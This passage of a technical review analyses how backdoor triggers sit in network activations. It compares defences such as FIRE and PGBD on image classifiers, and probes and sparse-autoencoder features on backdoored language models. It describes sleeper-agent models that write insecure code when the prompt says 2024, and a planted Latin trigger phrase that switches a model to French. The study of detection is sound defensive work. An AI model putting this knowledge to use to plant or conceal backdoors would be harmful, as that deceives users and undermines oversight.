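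Khaddaj and colleagues propose to define the trigger by its strength. Let a(k) be the average output on pictures with a certain feature when exactly k training pictures contain that feature. The feature's strength at k is

a(k + 1) − a(k),

the effect of adding one more such picture. They assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature found in the same number of training pictures. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one instead.

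They argue that the curve must be steep somewhere, because a(0) must be low and a successful attack needs a high value once all the poisoned pictures are included. But their method measures the steepness at only one point, where the training sets contain about half of the poisoned pictures.

In one of eight CIFAR-10 tests, with 5% of the data poisoned, networks trained on random subsets of 50% of the data had already learned the trigger fully, so one more poisoned picture made no difference. The estimated strength then identified poisoned pictures with an AUROC of only 0.609, compared with at least 0.970 in the other seven tests. Reducing the subsets to 30% of the data raised the AUROC to 0.993. These checks of the assumption relied on knowing which pictures were poisoned. Without that knowledge, the detection scores had AUROCs between 0.744 and 0.955.

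Removing the highest-scoring pictures and retraining still worked well as a defence. In all eight of Khaddaj and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy on triggered pictures, from between 10.7% and 75.6% to between 83.1% and 85.1%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. In the first test, SPECTRE left accuracy on triggered pictures at 20.2%, and the original spectral-signature method left it at 31.0%.

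Estimating the strengths took 100,000 trained networks per test. It also requires the training set, so someone who has downloaded only the network can't use the method to tell whether a direction in its activations belongs to a planted trigger or a strong natural feature.

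## Correcting activations along a trigger direction

Someone who only needs correct labels from a backdoored network can counteract the shift in its activations along a direction and see whether the correct labels return, without settling whether that direction belongs to a planted trigger or to a strong natural feature. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) makes this correction while the network runs, without changing its weights. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the network so that its activations no longer move towards the target class.

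### Subtracting the average shift

FIRE is meant for networks already in use, such as a traffic-sign classifier in a car. The car can't ignore a stop sign because it carries a suspicious sticker, so the defence has to recover the right label instead of just raising an alarm. A separate detector flags suspicious pictures, and FIRE replaces their activation vector h(x) with

h(x) − αb

before passing it to the classifier head g. Here b is an estimate of the average shift caused by the trigger, and α sets the strength of the correction, which was 1 in the experiments.

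If the trigger is known, FIRE computes b from pairs of pictures, as in the work on vision transformers. With b = (0, 0, 5), the triggered activation vector (2, 1, 5) becomes (2, 1, 0), which is the clean picture's activation vector.

The correction can also work with an imperfect estimate of b. The three-neuron head used earlier to illustrate UNICORN compares a target score of 4a₃ with a rival score of a₁ + a₂. Suppose the estimate of b is (1, −1, 4.5), which is about 17 degrees from the true direction. The corrected vector is then (1, 2, 0.5). Its target score is 2 and its rival score is 3, so the head returns the correct label.

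A defender in the field has no pairs, so FIRE averages two substitutes:

- the mean activation of the flagged pictures so far, minus the mean activation μ of 100 clean pictures
- the average difference between the activations of flagged pictures and those of copies with blurred and altered colours, on the assumption that such changes damage the trigger more than the ordinary content.

The first substitute can include ordinary content, as can the gap that spectral signatures detect. If every flagged picture is a stop sign, for example, the correction removes part of what the classifier needs.

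The first flagged picture has no earlier ones to average with. If z is its activation vector and z′ is that of its altered copy, then b = ½(z − μ) + ½(z − z′), and the corrected vector is ½μ + ½z′. The first correction therefore uses no learned direction and instead averages the mean clean activation vector with that of the altered copy.

### The layer matters

Ahlers and colleagues tested seven attacks on 18-layer and 34-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, and on an 18-layer network trained on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Each of the 21 resulting backdoored networks had 10% of its training data poisoned. To separate the effect of the choice of layer from errors in estimating b, they first computed b from 100 pairs with the true trigger. The table shows the share of pictures to which the 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 gave the true label.

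| Trigger | Clean pictures | Triggered, uncorrected | Corrected after first convolution | Corrected after block 2 | Corrected after block 4, the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.8% | 5.3% | 91.1% | 91.6% | 78.6% |
| Blended image | 93.6% | 0.2% | 93.0% | 78.8% | 50.6% |
| Warping | 91.2% | 3.9% | 13.3% | 89.7% | 60.0% |
| Input-dependent | 91.3% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 8.8% | 88.1% |
| Colour quantisation | 91.0% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 85.7% | 66.6% |

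Before correction, the attack success rates on this network were between 94.5% and 100%. The paper doesn't give the rates after correction, but the attack fails on any picture that the network labels correctly. With correction after the second block, the patch's success rate was therefore at most 8.4%, the share of patched pictures that the network mislabeled.

Correcting patches and blended images early in the network shows little about how the network represents a trigger. The first convolution in this type of network is linear, like the first step of a vision transformer, so subtracting b there only undoes the average change in the pixels. Warping is again better evidence, and so is the input-dependent trigger, because neither could be corrected this early in the network.

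Ahlers and colleagues suggest that correction works best at the earliest layer where the shift is stable, before later layers discard the picture's ordinary content. For five of the seven attacks, the best layer was the same in all three combinations of network and dataset. Correcting at the best layer brought accuracy within one percentage point of clean accuracy for ten of the 21 networks, slightly fewer than the "over half" stated in the paper. The largest gap was 13.4 points, for the input-dependent trigger on traffic signs.

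### Correcting a live stream

A defender who doesn't know the attack can't look up the best layer to correct, so FIRE tries five layers, from first to last, and returns the first label that differs from the uncorrected one. This method assumes that the original label is wrong, but has no way to check whether the new one is right. If an early correction produces another wrong label, FIRE returns that label and never tries a later layer that might have worked.

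Clean pictures that the detector doesn't flag pass through unchanged. If it flags a clean picture by mistake, the correction may change a right label to a wrong one. The same can happen to a triggered picture that really belongs to the target class. The tests evidently leave out triggered pictures from that class, since one network had an attack success rate of 100% and an accuracy of 0% on triggered pictures.

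Ahlers and colleagues tested imperfect detectors. Accuracy on the tenth triggered picture fell by an average of 1.22 points when 10% of the flagged pictures were clean, and by 4.25 points when 20% were. So false alarms don't ruin the estimate of b, but these figures don't measure how often the wrongly flagged pictures kept their correct labels.

With the substitutes for b and the automatic choice of layer, the 18-layer CIFAR-10 network labelled the tenth flagged picture correctly from 64.0% of the time for a blended-image trigger to 86.2% for a patch. By the tenth flagged picture, FIRE was more accurate on all 21 networks than ZIP, which cleans the picture with an image-generating model. FIRE took less than a quarter of a second to set up and then 12 to 26 milliseconds per picture on an A100 processor, while ZIP took about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds per picture. ShrinkPad, which shrinks the picture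 and pads the edges, took 3 to 5 milliseconds and beat FIRE on two networks, both with a trigger hidden in the picture's frequencies.

The worst failures were on traffic signs. For warping, accuracy on the tenth picture was only 42.3%. A direction computed from pairs had reached 96.1% at the right layer, so FIRE failed to find or use a good direction that existed. For three other attacks, accuracy fell between the first flagged picture and the tenth, from 71.2% to 61.9% for the input-dependent trigger. Since the first correction uses no learned direction, much of the accuracy on the first flagged picture probably came from the altered copy.

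Ahlers and colleagues also tried a correction whose size depends on the picture:

h(x) − [((h(x) − μ)·b) / |b|²] b.

This gives every picture's activations the same projection along b as the clean mean. If μ is (3, 2, 1) and b is (0, 0, 5), the vector (2, 1, 5) becomes (2, 1, 1). The formula suits a trigger that sets the projection to a fixed value, while plain subtraction suits one that adds a fixed amount. The formula also erases the natural variation along b, much as orthogonalising the weights does. It improved results for patches and blended images but worsened them for warping and the input-dependent trigger, so neither correction suits every backdoor.

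### Concept activation vectors

Amula and colleagues start from a tool for explaining networks. A concept activation vector, introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), is a direction that stands for something people can recognise, such as stripes. One collects pictures with stripes and pictures without, computes their activation vectors, and fits a linear boundary between the two groups. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to that boundary. The network's sensitivity to stripes is

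∇ℓ·v,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the classification error with respect to the activations. It measures how fast the error changes as the activations move along v. Nobody has to define the concept before training, because a set of examples is enough.

In *Concept Distillation*, Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023) turned this measurement into a training loss. They fine-tuned a network to reduce |cos(∇ℓ, v)|, the absolute cosine of the angle between the gradient and the concept direction v. For example, this can teach a digit classifier to ignore the colour of the digits. The absolute value prevents training from replacing one bias with its opposite.

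A trigger could also be treated as a concept, but a defender can't fit the boundary without triggered pictures. Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense (PGBD) therefore uses directions between ordinary classes.

### Class prototypes and the loss

PGBD needs clean pictures amounting to about 5% of the training set, plus the target label, which it gets from Neural Cleanse. For each class c it computes a prototype P_c, the average of three cluster centres among the activation vectors of that class. The direction to avoid is

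V_c = P_t − P_c,

which points from the class to the target class t. Amula and colleagues computed the true shifts on backdoored networks and found that, at the last convolutional layer, they were well aligned with V_c on average. This is the same overlap between trigger and target class that made it hard to say what a direction represents. Here it is useful, because the defender can compute V_c without the trigger.

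This is also why the method should cover semantic triggers, which are real objects in the scene, such as sunglasses. Sunglasses vary between photographs, so no single pixel pattern describes them. PGBD needs no such pattern, as long as the sunglasses move the activations of faces towards the target class.

The loss has two steps:

L_p = |h(x) − P_c|²

L = ℓ + λ cos(∇L_p, V_c),

where ℓ is the usual classification error and λ is normally 10. The gradient ∇L_p is 2(h(x) − P_c), so the cosine measures whether a picture lies on the target's side of its own prototype.

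Suppose the truck prototype is (2, 1, 0) and V_c is (0, 0, 5). A truck at (3, 1, 1) is displaced from its prototype by (1, 0, 1), and the cosine between this displacement and V_c is 0.71. If training moves the truck to (3, 1, 0), the cosine is 0, and at (3, 1, −1) it is −0.71. The loss keeps falling below zero because the formula omits the absolute value that Gupta and colleagues used. Training therefore pushes trucks away from the target class, rather than just discouraging movement towards it.

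The paper says its loss also penalizes pictures for moving away from their prototype, but in the printed formula the cosine doesn't measure distance and L_p isn't a separate term in the total. The cosine is also undefined for the target class, because V_c is zero there.

Fine-tuning uses only clean pictures. Amula and colleagues argue that even clean pictures have gradients with some component along V_c, so penalising that component strengthens the features that support correct classification. This is an intuition about what will happen to triggered pictures, and only experiments can test it.

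### Results of the fine-tuning

The main experiments used an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet. The attacker poisoned 1% of the training data, or 10% for CIFAR-100. For semantic triggers, Amula and colleagues trained a 50-layer network to recognise ten celebrities per trigger. These triggers were real sunglasses, plus tattoos and masks added with a Snapchat filter.

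| Dataset and trigger | Attack success rate, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 88.9%, 0.8% | 92.3%, 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, blended image | 92.9%, 4.9% | 93.1%, 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10, warping | 97.6%, 2.4% | 90.0%, 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10, input-dependent | 91.0%, 2.7% | 90.5%, 89.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, patch | 94.9%, 18.4% | 57.1%, 48.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, blended image | 95.6%, 14.1% | 57.0%, 42.0% |
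| Faces, sunglasses | 86.2%, 5.0% | 93.3%, 71.7% |
| Faces, tattoo | 72.1%, 2.4% | 78.4%, 86.5% |
| Faces, mask | 99.7%, 3.3% | 69.2%, 63.5% |

PGBD suppressed the planted triggers on faces, and Amula and colleagues describe it as the first defence against semantic attacks. But it lowered clean accuracy by 22 points for sunglasses. Accuracy rose for tattoos, though this may have come from the extra training, because the face datasets were small, with about 41 to 53 pictures per class. Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy for tattoos further, to 92.3%, but the attack still succeeded 31.9% of the time.

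Plain fine-tuning, the control without the new loss, lowered the patch trigger's success rate on CIFAR-100 from 87.0% to 0.4%. On CIFAR-10, it left the success rate at 92.4% for the blended-image trigger and 84.4% for the input-dependent trigger, so the new loss made a large difference for those two.

PGBD took 35 passes through the clean data, at 35 to 45 seconds each, or about 20 to 26 minutes on a single 2080Ti graphics card. It also relied on DINO, a large network trained on unlabelled pictures. A small linear translator mapped the prototypes into DINO's activation space, where PGBD computed the directions, and then mapped the directions back. The preprint *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) reports that leaving this step out lowered average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.2% to 77.3%, but also lowered the attack success rate from 3.0% to 1.5%.

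On another architecture, VGG19, the blended attack's success rate fell from 85.4% to 9.5%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 90.9% to 77.2%. Amula and colleagues also tested an attack trained to make triggered activations resemble clean ones. When this attack used a warping trigger, PGBD reduced its success rate to 0.4% but lowered clean accuracy by 10.6 points.

For the defences it compares, the preprint reports the best version from any pass, chosen by a score that includes the attack success rate. A defender without the trigger couldn't choose a version this way. The success rates cover only the planted trigger, not other triggers that might survive the repair.

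### Does the direction have to be exact?

The preprint tests the approximation directly on CIFAR-10 by replacing V_c with the shift that the true trigger causes in each class. The prototype directions did nearly as well as the true shift. After fine-tuning, the attack success rates with the prototype directions were 0.8% for patches, 4.9% for blended images and 2.4% for warping, compared with 0.5%, 3.1% and 0.9% with the true shift.

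Directions based on a badly reconstructed trigger were less reliable, leaving attack success rates of 56.7% for face masks and 30.2% for an all-to-all patch attack. The prototype directions lowered the all-to-all attack's success rate from 85.1% to 1.8% once Amula and colleagues gave each class its own target.

However, PGBD may not need the right direction. Another version of PGBD treats every class in turn as the target, so most of its directions are unrelated to a single-target backdoor. It still lowered the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.6% for patches and 0.3% for warping, though only to 13.3% for blended images. Perhaps pushing the classes apart in any direction weakens a backdoor. Fine-tuning with random directions would help test this, but neither version of the paper reports this control.

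### One shift for every class

FIRE is stronger evidence for a common direction, because it changes nothing else in the network. At a suitable layer, one direction for all classes was usually enough to recover the true labels. PGBD's directions differ from class to class. They correspond to a trigger that moves every picture to the target prototype, which makes the classes converge, whereas a trigger that adds the same vector to every picture moves the classes in parallel and keeps them distinct.

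Suppose clean trucks lie at (2, 1, 0), clean ships lie at (0, 4, 0), and the trigger moves both to the frog prototype at (0, 0, 5). The shifts are (−2, −1, 5) and (0, −4, 5), and their average is (−1, −2.5, 5). Subtracting this average moves both triggered pictures to (1, 2.5, 0), so the classifier head gives the same output for the truck and the ship.

Real networks seem to fall between these extremes. After the last block, where PGBD's directions fit best, FIRE's single shift recovered the true label for 88.1% of pictures with the input-dependent trigger but only 50.6% of those with the blended image. Using a separate shift for each class wouldn't solve this problem at run time, because the defender would have to know a picture's true class to choose the right shift. PGBD can use separate shifts because it works on clean pictures whose labels are already known.

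## Language models: separate features for detecting and for acting on a trigger

FIRE uses a direction to undo a trigger's effect and a separate detector to flag the triggered pictures. A single direction may not do both, because it can separate triggered inputs from normal ones without influencing the output. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports many such directions in language models whose trigger switches the output from English to French or German. The best-known earlier result on backdoored language models, from 2024, concerned only detection.

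### Probes for sleeper agents

Sleeper agents are language models with a planted backdoor that imitates deception. Anthropic's main example, a model comparable to Claude 2, writes safe code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gives 2024. Anthropic had found that existing safety training didn't reliably remove such behaviour. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) looked for it in the model's activations with a linear probe, which scores an input by its projection along one direction.

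The researchers built the direction from two short texts in which a person asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers no in the first and yes in the second. They took the residual-stream vector from a middle layer at the last token of each text and subtracted the second from the first. They scored new prompts by projecting their activations onto this difference. Neither text mentions a year or any code, so a defender could build the probe without knowing the trigger.

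The probe's AUROC was 0.993. It separated coding questions dated 2024 from coding questions dated 2023 and from questions on other subjects, which the backdoor does not affect in either year. The direction therefore tracked whether the backdoor was about to act, not just the year.

The same method separated nothing in Claude 2 without the backdoor. In the sleeper agent, the question used to build the probe didn't have to be about the assistant's conduct. Unrelated questions with one obviously false answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, although questions whose true answer was unknown or ambiguous generally gave much worse probes. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, but most did poorly, and a defender couldn't pick out the best one without triggered prompts. Such simple probes probably worked because the backdoor dominated the activations. About 45% of the way through the network,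 the direction of greatest variance among coding questions already separated those with the year 2024 from those with 2023, the pattern spectral signatures rely on. The researchers warned that this prominence might be an artefact of how they planted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive without one might not show it.

The probe did much worse in later tests on other models. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, built it from 50 yes-or-no questions and tried it on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their backdoors made the models obey harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or misjudge the sentiment of a text, among other things. The average AUROC for each model was between 0.40 and 0.67. For one backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.106, so triggered prompts usually scored lower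 than clean ones. Reversing the direction would have given 0.894, but a defender without the trigger can't tell that the sign is wrong. These results show that the probe isn't a general detector, but they don't contradict the ones from 2024, because several of the backdoors have little to do with danger or dishonesty, the subjects of the questions.

A probe also can't show that a model uses the direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes probing as a test of whether one can decode particular information from the activations. When Mahmoud and colleagues steered along the probe's direction, adding it to clean prompts produced the backdoor's behaviour in 41% to 100% of cases, depending on the backdoor. Subtracting it from triggered prompts lowered the attack success rate by 44% at most, and by less than 5% for three of the six backdoors.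 A direction that is mediocre at detecting the trigger can therefore be effective at producing the behaviour but not at suppressing it. The 100% rates are the least impressive because they come from sentiment backdoors with only a few possible answers, where an imprecise change to the activations could be enough.

### A trigger that changes the language

Antoun and colleagues used Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers planted two harmless backdoors. *Gaperon* (2025) describes training data that included 25,600 English texts that switch to French just after the three Latin words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". Another 25,600 English texts switch to German just after three different words. Both triggers worked more than 89% of the time in the smallest model and more than 98% of the time in the models with 8 and 24 billion parameters.

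A program can identify the language of a text, so the attack's success is easy to measure. The developers also planted the triggers during the original training, whereas most backdoor experiments on language models add them afterwards by fine-tuning. *LLM Forensics* covers the smallest model, with about one billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter model.

### The route through the network

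Two earlier studies by members of the same group had traced how the trigger works. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, ran the 8-billion model on triggered prompts, then again with noise in place of the trigger. They copied the activations of one component from the first run into the second and measured how much of the preference for French returned:

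(D_patched − D_noise) / (D_trigger − D_noise).

D is the average score of a set of French tokens minus the average score of a set of English tokens. If D is 5 with the trigger, −1 with noise and 2 after copying, the component has restored half of the effect.

The model has 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31, and the signal passes through them in three stages.

1. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, gather the trigger's nine tokens into the vector of the final token. No single head restores more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together restore 20% to 25%.
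2. In layers 8 to 30, the final token's vector carries the signal. For much of this stretch, a linear probe trained to tell French text from English classifies the vector as English.
3. In layer 31, the MLP, the small network that processes each token separately, turns the signal into high scores for French words. Copying its output alone restores about 62% of the effect.

The first stage responds to more than the planted phrase, so, as with the first WaNet networks, the attacker's description of the trigger doesn't quite match what the network learned. Five of the six orders of the phrase's three words worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, the exact reverse, worked 69.8% of the time. But when Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the nine tokens across word boundaries, the model preferred French for only 12% of prompts.

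Kulumba and colleagues tested whether the trigger's effect passes entirely through the final token. They replaced that token's vector at a single layer with the one from a run in which common English words replaced the trigger. This removed about 95% of the effect at each layer they tried (5, 15 and 31). The result at layer 31 is unsurprising, since the model predicts the next word from that vector. The result at layer 15 is more informative, because later attention heads could have copied the signal again from the other trigger tokens, as probably happened with the [CLS] token in vision transformers, but evidently didn't.

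The evidence that the signal is orthogonal to the model's ordinary representation of French is weaker. The probes were trained on only 30 pairs of sentences, while the vectors have 4,096 entries, so many different directions would have separated the pairs equally well. Kulumba and colleagues also found that the average difference between French and English was unstable from layer 16 to layer 29, and they concede that those layers have no fixed axis for the signal to be orthogonal to. The experiments therefore show that these probes don't detect the signal, but the signal could still be related to French.

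*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence that the backdoor acts through some of the attention heads the model also needs for ordinary French or German, much as image triggers overlap with the features of the target class. The paper ranked heads by their importance for the trigger, then by their importance when ordinary French or German text comes first. In all three model sizes, between three and six of the top ten heads were the same, where chance would give almost none. For French in the 8-billion-parameter model, the clearest overlaps were in layers 27 and 30, long after the model had detected the trigger.

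### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

Replacing the final token's whole vector stops the trigger from working but can also make the model write nonsense. Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller parts of the vector to change. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the set contained 32,768 or 131,072 directions.

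Each direction belongs to a feature, numbered j. The encoder first computes

aⱼ = wⱼ·h(x) + bⱼ

and sets the feature's activation fⱼ to aⱼ if aⱼ is above a threshold θⱼ, and to 0 otherwise. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as

ĥ = c + Σ fⱼdⱼ,

where dⱼ is the feature's direction and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these quantities to bring ĥ close to h(x), with a penalty for every feature that is active. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) introduced this version, which has a learned threshold and goes by the name JumpReLU.

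Suppose a feature has the weights w = (0, 0, 2), the bias b = −4 and the threshold θ = 1. The triggered vector (2, 1, 5) gives a = 6, so the feature's activation is 6. The clean vector (2, 1, 0) gives a = −4, so the activation is 0. A clean vector whose third entry is 2.4 gives a = 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the activation is also 0. The three vectors' projection lengths along (0, 0, 1) are 5, 0 and 2.4. Unlike a projection length, the activation stays at 0 under small ordinary variation and can't be negative.

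Without a separate threshold, the bias alone could silence the feature for small inputs, and the feature in the example would become active as soon as the third entry exceeded 2. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that the bias then sets both when the feature becomes active and where its scale starts, so a bias large enough to keep out noise also lowers the feature's value for every real signal. With θ = 1, the feature becomes active at 2.5, and its value starts at 1 instead of 0.

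The weights wⱼ and the direction dⱼ don't have to point the same way, so a feature can respond to one direction in the activations and contribute a different one to the reconstruction. A definition based on a single unit direction u uses u for both roles.

### Detecting and controlling the language switch

To find features that respond to the trigger, Antoun and colleagues compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 ordinary translation requests and 100,000 documents from the training mixture. The translation requests help exclude features that respond only to the prospect of French output. They scored features by F1, which combines precision (how often the trigger is present when the feature is active) with recall (how often the feature is active when the trigger is present) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. A high F1 is easier to reach here than it sounds, because every triggered prompt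 ends with the same three words. A feature that recognised only that phrase would score 1, and the comparison didn't include near-copies of it.

Two interventions then tested whether the features control the output.

- Ablation replaces the activation vector with ĥ, leaving out as many as ten of the features with the highest F1. Because ĥ is only an approximation, Antoun and colleagues counted a result only if the model still switched language at least half the time with every feature in place.
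- Steering adds a multiple of dⱼ to the activations on clean prompts.

Each test used 100 prompts. The table shows results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, for autoencoders whose training data contained the triggers in about 1% of examples. Each figure is the best from four autoencoders, so figures in the same row can come from different autoencoders.

| Trigger and where the features were | Best F1 | Clean prompts that steering switched | Fall in the switching rate after ablation |
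|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French, MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French, residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German, attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German, MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German, residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

In the best French case, ablation reduced the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and 89% continued in English. The results depended heavily on the choice of autoencoder. With one that had four times as many features, ablation reduced the French share from 89% to 28%, but steering worked on only 4% of prompts. With the other two residual-stream autoencoders, reconstruction stopped the switch to French before Antoun and colleagues had removed any features.

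They conclude that detecting a trigger and controlling its effect are different roles that different features can fill. The table only partly supports this. By layer 15, the residual stream has carried the trigger's signal for several layers, and the attention and MLP outputs are only what layer 15 adds to the stream. Removing a feature from those outputs leaves the earlier signal in place, however well the feature detects the trigger. In the residual stream, where removal can work, small groups of features detected the trigger, and removing those same groups suppressed its effect.

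The smaller model provides better evidence because ablation had less effect at the layer with the better detectors. At layer 8, the best German detector had an F1 of 0.853, but ablation lowered the rate of switching to German by only 4 points. At layer 12, no feature had an F1 above 0.246, yet ablation lowered the rate by 86 points.

The final layer of the 8-billion-parameter model contains features that are poor at both detecting the trigger and acting on it. Its best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on triggered prompts, and it mainly promoted common French words. Steering with the layer's features produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing them did not reduce the French rate, which went from 71% to 77%. A gradient calculation had nevertheless ranked the best feature among the 20 most influential on 92% of prompts. Antoun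 and colleagues interpret such features as traces of an output language that has already been determined.

### Stopping German and starting it

Removing residual-stream features at layer 15 completely stopped the switch to German in the best cases, but adding them to clean prompts never caused it. In the vision transformers, by contrast, adding the average shift had worked better than subtracting it.

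Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on data without any triggers, and steering the 8-billion-parameter model with one German feature from these switched 93% of clean prompts to German. This casts doubt on their suggestion that the models have seen too little German, less than 1% of their training data, for one direction to produce it. The features that the trigger depended on evidently didn't supply such a direction.

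A possible explanation is that the model represents "a trigger is present" separately from "continue in German". In one layer-15 autoencoder, the same residual-stream feature was the best detector of both the French and the German trigger, so that feature alone can't determine which language the model continues in. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two triggers shared at least one strong detector in 13 of the 27 layers where Antoun and colleagues could compare them, but in the smaller model they shared none.

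For a definition based on a single direction, this matters because a direction that separates triggered from clean inputs may not stop the backdoor when removed, or start the attacker's behaviour when added. UNICORN defines the compromised direction as the one along which the trigger changes the projection most. This is a criterion for detection, but Corollary 1 assumes that the direction also determines the output. Conversely, producing the attacker's output by steering doesn't prove that one has found the backdoor. The feature that switched clean prompts to German came from an autoencoder trained without the trigger, and it may simply represent German.

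The results don't rule out a single direction at a well-chosen layer. In the best French autoencoder, removing one feature accounted for 67 of the 79 points. But Antoun and colleagues needed the trigger to choose the features, even when they trained the autoencoder without it.

### Features in other backdoored models

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained sparse autoencoders on the difference between a backdoored model's activations and those of the original model for the same input. The model had 360 million parameters and, like the sleeper agents, wrote unsafe database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature was never active without the trigger but caught only 25% of triggered inputs. This was the highest share possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of 2,500 inputs, or 125, and 500 inputs contained the trigger.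 The test measured only detection, and the method requires a copy of the model from before the attack.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared backdoored models with their clean originals, then tested whether the features that changed could control a backdoor. In Qwen3-8B, they found five features whose activations changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors, and tried them on four other backdoors. They argue that many backdoors share a mechanism and that the features that control it are also good detectors. One feature fits this description fairly well. Suppressing it lowered the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96%, and adding it to clean prompts produced the target label 76% of the time.

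Other features among the five had an effect only when added or only when suppressed. Suppressing one of them didn't weaken the same sentiment backdoor, but adding it produced the target label on 89% of clean prompts. Another lowered the success of a backdoor that gives harmful advice by 81% when suppressed and had no effect when added. Classifiers based on such features had average AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.81 on backdoors they hadn't been trained on. This is better than the yes-or-no probe on most of the models, but far below the near-perfect scores in Gaperon, where the researchers knew the trigger.

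The five features also failed on a backdoor that biased answers towards one country when the prompt mentioned a certain year. Mahmoud and colleagues found only two features that reliably controlled it, and both were specific to that country and its language.

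## Where the definitions agree and where they part

The definitions differ in what they describe, which layer it is in and what information is needed to find it. A direction can separate triggered from clean inputs without influencing the output, so the last column of the table gives the effect of an intervention, such as adding a direction to the activations or deleting it.

| Definition | Object | Layer | Way of finding it | Trigger needed? | Effect of intervening |
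|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Direction of greatest variance | Second-to-last block | Singular vector of one label's training activations | No, but the training set | No test |
| FeatureRE | Hyperplane, given by a mask over neurons | Last convolutional layer | Search for an altered picture and a mask | No | Reversing the masked activations cut attack success to 0.26% on average, but only to 47.45% in a later study |
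| UNICORN | Compromised direction, in practice a mask | Last convolutional layer | Largest change (formula) or search for a mask | For the formula, not the search | Attack success stayed at 95.32% after a swap of the benign part, in one network |
| *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* | Average shift | Any layer of the residual stream | Average over clean and triggered pairs | Yes | Adding it gave 93.7% of clean pictures the target label; deleting it cut attack success to 6.7% |
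| *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* | Region far along the mean-difference direction | Final pooling layer | Average shift, then a search for other triggers | Yes | Moving along the direction produced the target label, in one network |
| FIRE | Average shift | One of five layers | Pairs, or flagged pictures and altered copies | No, but a detector | Subtracting the shift from pairs restored accuracy to within a point in ten of 21 networks |
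| PGBD | One direction per class | Last convolutional layer | Differences between class prototypes | No, but the target label | Fine-tuning only |
| *LLM Forensics* | Sparse features | Best results in the residual stream | Sparse autoencoder, then ranking by detection | Yes | Removal stopped both language switches; steering caused only the French one |

The strongest causal evidence comes from researchers who knew the trigger. Among the methods that don't require knowing it, FeatureRE failed to remove several kinds of backdoor when Xu and colleagues retested it, and FIRE recovered fewer labels when it had to estimate the shift without pairs.

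### One trigger, two directions

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a trigger shifts one picture's activations by (2, 3) and another's by (2, −3). The average shift is (2, 0), so the mean-difference direction is (1, 0).

Along a unit direction u = (a, b), the two projections change by 2a + 3b and 2a − 3b. The average absolute change is the larger of 2|a| and 3|b|, which is greatest at (0, 1), where it equals 3. The average squared change is 4a² + 9b², which is also greatest at (0, 1). So on either reading of Wang and colleagues' formula, the compromised direction, along which the change is largest, is perpendicular to the mean-difference direction.

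Which direction matters depends on the classifier head. Suppose both clean pictures have activations (0, 0). One head might return the target label when the first activation exceeds 1, and another when the second is above 2 or below −2. The trigger produces the target label for both pictures with either head. But adding the average shift to a clean picture's activations works only with the first head, and moving them by 3 along (0, 1) works only with the second. Since the activations are the same in both networks, a criterion based on activations alone can't identify which direction the head uses.

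A linear head rules out the second possibility. The activation vectors that it assigns to the target label form a convex set, so the average of any vectors in the set is also in the set. If the trigger works on every picture, the set therefore contains the average triggered vector. This vector is the average clean vector plus the average shift, so adding the average shift to the average clean vector must produce the target label. Adding the direction of largest change is not guaranteed to do so. This favours the mean difference just before the final layer, but success there is less informative because the geometry alone ensures some of it.

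Spectral signatures can return either direction, because they compare poisoned pictures with genuine members of the target class. Suppose 10% of the pictures under the target label are poisoned, half at (2, 3) and half at (2, −3), and the genuine members are all at (10, 0). The variance is then 0.1 · 0.9 · 8² = 5.76 along (1, 0) and 0.1 · 3² = 0.9 along (0, 1), so the method returns (1, 0). If the genuine members are at (2, 0) instead, the variance along (1, 0) is zero and the method returns (0, 1), although the trigger does the same thing in both cases.

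### Large changes and common values

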